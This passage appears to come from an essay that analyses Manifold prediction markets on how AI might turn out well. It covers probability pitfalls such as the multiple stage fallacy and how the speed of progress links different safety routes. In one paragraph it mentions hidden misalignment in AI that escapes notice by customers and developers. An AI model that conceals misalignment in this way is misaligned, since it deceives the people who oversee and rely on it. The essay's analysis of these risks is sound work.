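| A tremendous effort delays AI until people solve alignment | 6% |
| A different kind of AI, much easier to align, replaces today's | 6% |
| The world delays powerful AI until people can enhance themselves | 3% |
| Competing AIs reach a balance that includes people | 1.5% |
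| AIs that can't align their successors cooperate with people | 1.3% |

Gradual progress does well here, while cautious AIs and a balance among AIs both have very little support. No option in the table corresponds to trade under law. The option closest to the hope based on diminishing returns is that nothing could become so capable that it no longer needed people's cooperation. It stood at only about 1.5 per cent when the market was new.

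The prices assume an okay outcome, so the chance that AI goes well for a particular reason also depends on how likely an okay outcome is. If someone puts that likelihood at 80 per cent, a price of 18 per cent for gradual progress means about a 14 per cent chance that AI goes well for that reason. If they put it at 10 per cent, the chance is less than 2 per cent.

Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard for "okay". Existing humans must not die or suffer some other awful fate, and the future must achieve at least 20 per cent of the value it could have had if AI had gone as well as possible. An AI that let humanity flourish on Earth forever but kept nearly all of the universe for itself would fail this test. The market is therefore a poor guide to whether people will avoid catastrophe, because some futures that don't count as "okay" would leave them safe and in charge of their own affairs.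 One user thought achieving a fifth of the possible value would be much harder than solving alignment.

Manifold users bet with play money, and this market doesn't close until 2200, so anyone who corrects a wrong price today may wait decades to be paid. Every option assumes that people survive, which weakens one trader's complaint that nobody can collect their winnings if they are dead. Small trades can also move prices a lot. One user reported pushing an option from 1 to 8 per cent after wondering whether a wide range of superintelligences might come to value happiness, but it was back at 1.3 per cent by February.

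Somebody would also have to decide why things had gone well. If progress was slow and developers used the time to align AI, the slow progress and the alignment work could both be reasons, but the market is supposed to have one answer. A user predicted that people would argue over which outcome had occurred while the real danger was still to come.

A smaller companion market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, lets several reasons be true at once. In April 2026 it gave these prices:

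| Description of an okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| People slow AI down ("brakes hit") | 52% |
| Huge alignment effort | 49% |
| Slow and gradual gains in capability | 48% |
| Alignment relatively easy | 41% |
| Some limit on AI's capability | 40% |
| People don't slow AI down ("brakes not hit") | 28% |
| Major limit on AI's capability | 20% |
| Alignment unnecessary | 14% |

In this market, a limit on capability looks far more important than in the main one, partly because it only has to be true of a good outcome, not the single reason for it. The high price for a huge alignment effort also suggests that traders expect other favourable conditions more to help alignment research than to replace it, and only 14 per cent of the betting favours a world where alignment is unnecessary. But only about 25 people had traded. The prices for hitting and not hitting the brakes add up to 80 per cent,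 so either some good outcomes fit neither description or traders had left an obvious inconsistency uncorrected.

### What two chances of 30 per cent make together

Suppose two routes each have a 30 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe. The chance that at least one works is the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both work, so it depends on whether one route's success makes the other's more or less likely.

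| Relation between the routes | Chance that both work | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| They work in exactly the same circumstances | 30% | 30% |
| They are independent | 9% | 51% |
| They can't both work | 0% | 60% |

In the first case, the second route adds nothing. Two routes may come close to this if the same danger defeats both. For example, hidden misalignment can go unnoticed both by customers and by developers who rely on gradual progress to reveal faults. Routes can also interfere with each other. Newton mentions the idea of letting AI companies collaborate on safety without breaking competition law, and the fear that the leading companies would use this to consolidate their power. That could make a common limit easier to agree on but leave fewer independent AIs to keep one another in check.

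The analysis that divides "alignment by default" into techniques, markets and governments gives ambiguous figures. Its chances of 15, 30, 20 and 35 per cent add up to 100, so they look like shares of all possible outcomes. But the figure for markets is labelled "given training isn't" and the figure for government is labelled "given market isn't", which suggests that these two are conditional probabilities.

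If those words have their usual meaning in probability, the 30 per cent applies only to the 85 per cent of cases where techniques fail, and the 20 per cent applies only where techniques and markets both fail.

| What is enough | Figures as shares of all outcomes | Figures as conditional chances |
|---|---|---|
| Default techniques | 15% | 15% |
| Markets as well | 30% | 25.5% |
| Government as well | 20% | 11.9% |
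| Something more unusual | 35% | 47.6% |

On the second reading, the chance that people need something more unusual is nearly 48 per cent instead of 35. The first reading is more likely, because the last figure then brings the total to exactly 100. Either way, these are one person's rough guesses, and the choice of reading changes the result more than much of the evidence could.

### Why long lists mislead

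Yudkowsky warned that his own market could make a good outcome from AI look too likely. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when they estimate its parts separately than when they estimate it as a whole. He had written 15 stories in which AI goes well, which gave readers 15 chances to overestimate one, and the descriptions were too short to include the reasons against each.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI goes well, then reads the 15 stories and gives each a 5 per cent chance. If only one of the stories can come true, the chances add up to 75 per cent. If the stories are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 54 per cent. Either way, the reader's estimate has more than doubled, though they may have learned nothing new about AI.

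A long list of steps can mislead in the opposite direction. If each of the five steps in the argument for catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance of being true once the earlier ones are, all five have only a 33 per cent chance. Dividing the same argument into ten steps and keeping 80 per cent for each would give 11 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. One Manifold user replied that there really are even more ways for AI to go well than he had listed. That may be true, but the number of ways doesn't show their total probability.

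Hanania's list of eight reasons for hope shares this problem and has another. He multiplied the chances of each reason failing to get a 12 per cent chance that all eight fail, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If a sudden jump in capability would undermine several of his reasons at once, the true chance that all eight fail is higher.

### How slower progress helps the market

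The speed of progress affects several routes. Suppose each round of market correction takes six months and has a 30 per cent chance of removing a particular dangerous fault. If developers have one year before AI becomes too powerful to stop, they get two rounds and a 51 per cent chance of removing the fault in time. With two years the chance rises to 76 per cent, and with four years to 94 per cent. Diminishing returns, a legal waiting period or a limit on capability could each provide the extra time.

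But if customers can't see the fault, each round has almost no chance of removing it, so more rounds hardly help. Slower progress would still give researchers time to invent better tests, which is why Pachocki ties his proposed limit to progress in monitoring instead of a fixed date.

The speed of AI progress affects many routes, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely, and that market correction and ordinary government regulation each have a 50 per cent chance of working if progress is slow and a 10 per cent chance if it is fast. Each route then has a 30 per cent chance overall, as in the earlier example. If nothing else connects them, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent when progress is slow and 19 per cent when it is fast, which averages 47 per cent.

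That is only a little below the 51 per cent for independent routes, but it depends heavily on how fast progress is. If progress were fast, the chance would fall to 19 per cent, and adding a third route with the same weakness would raise it only to 27 per cent. If people instead raised the chance of slow progress from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance that at least one of the original two routes worked would rise from 47 to 58 per cent.
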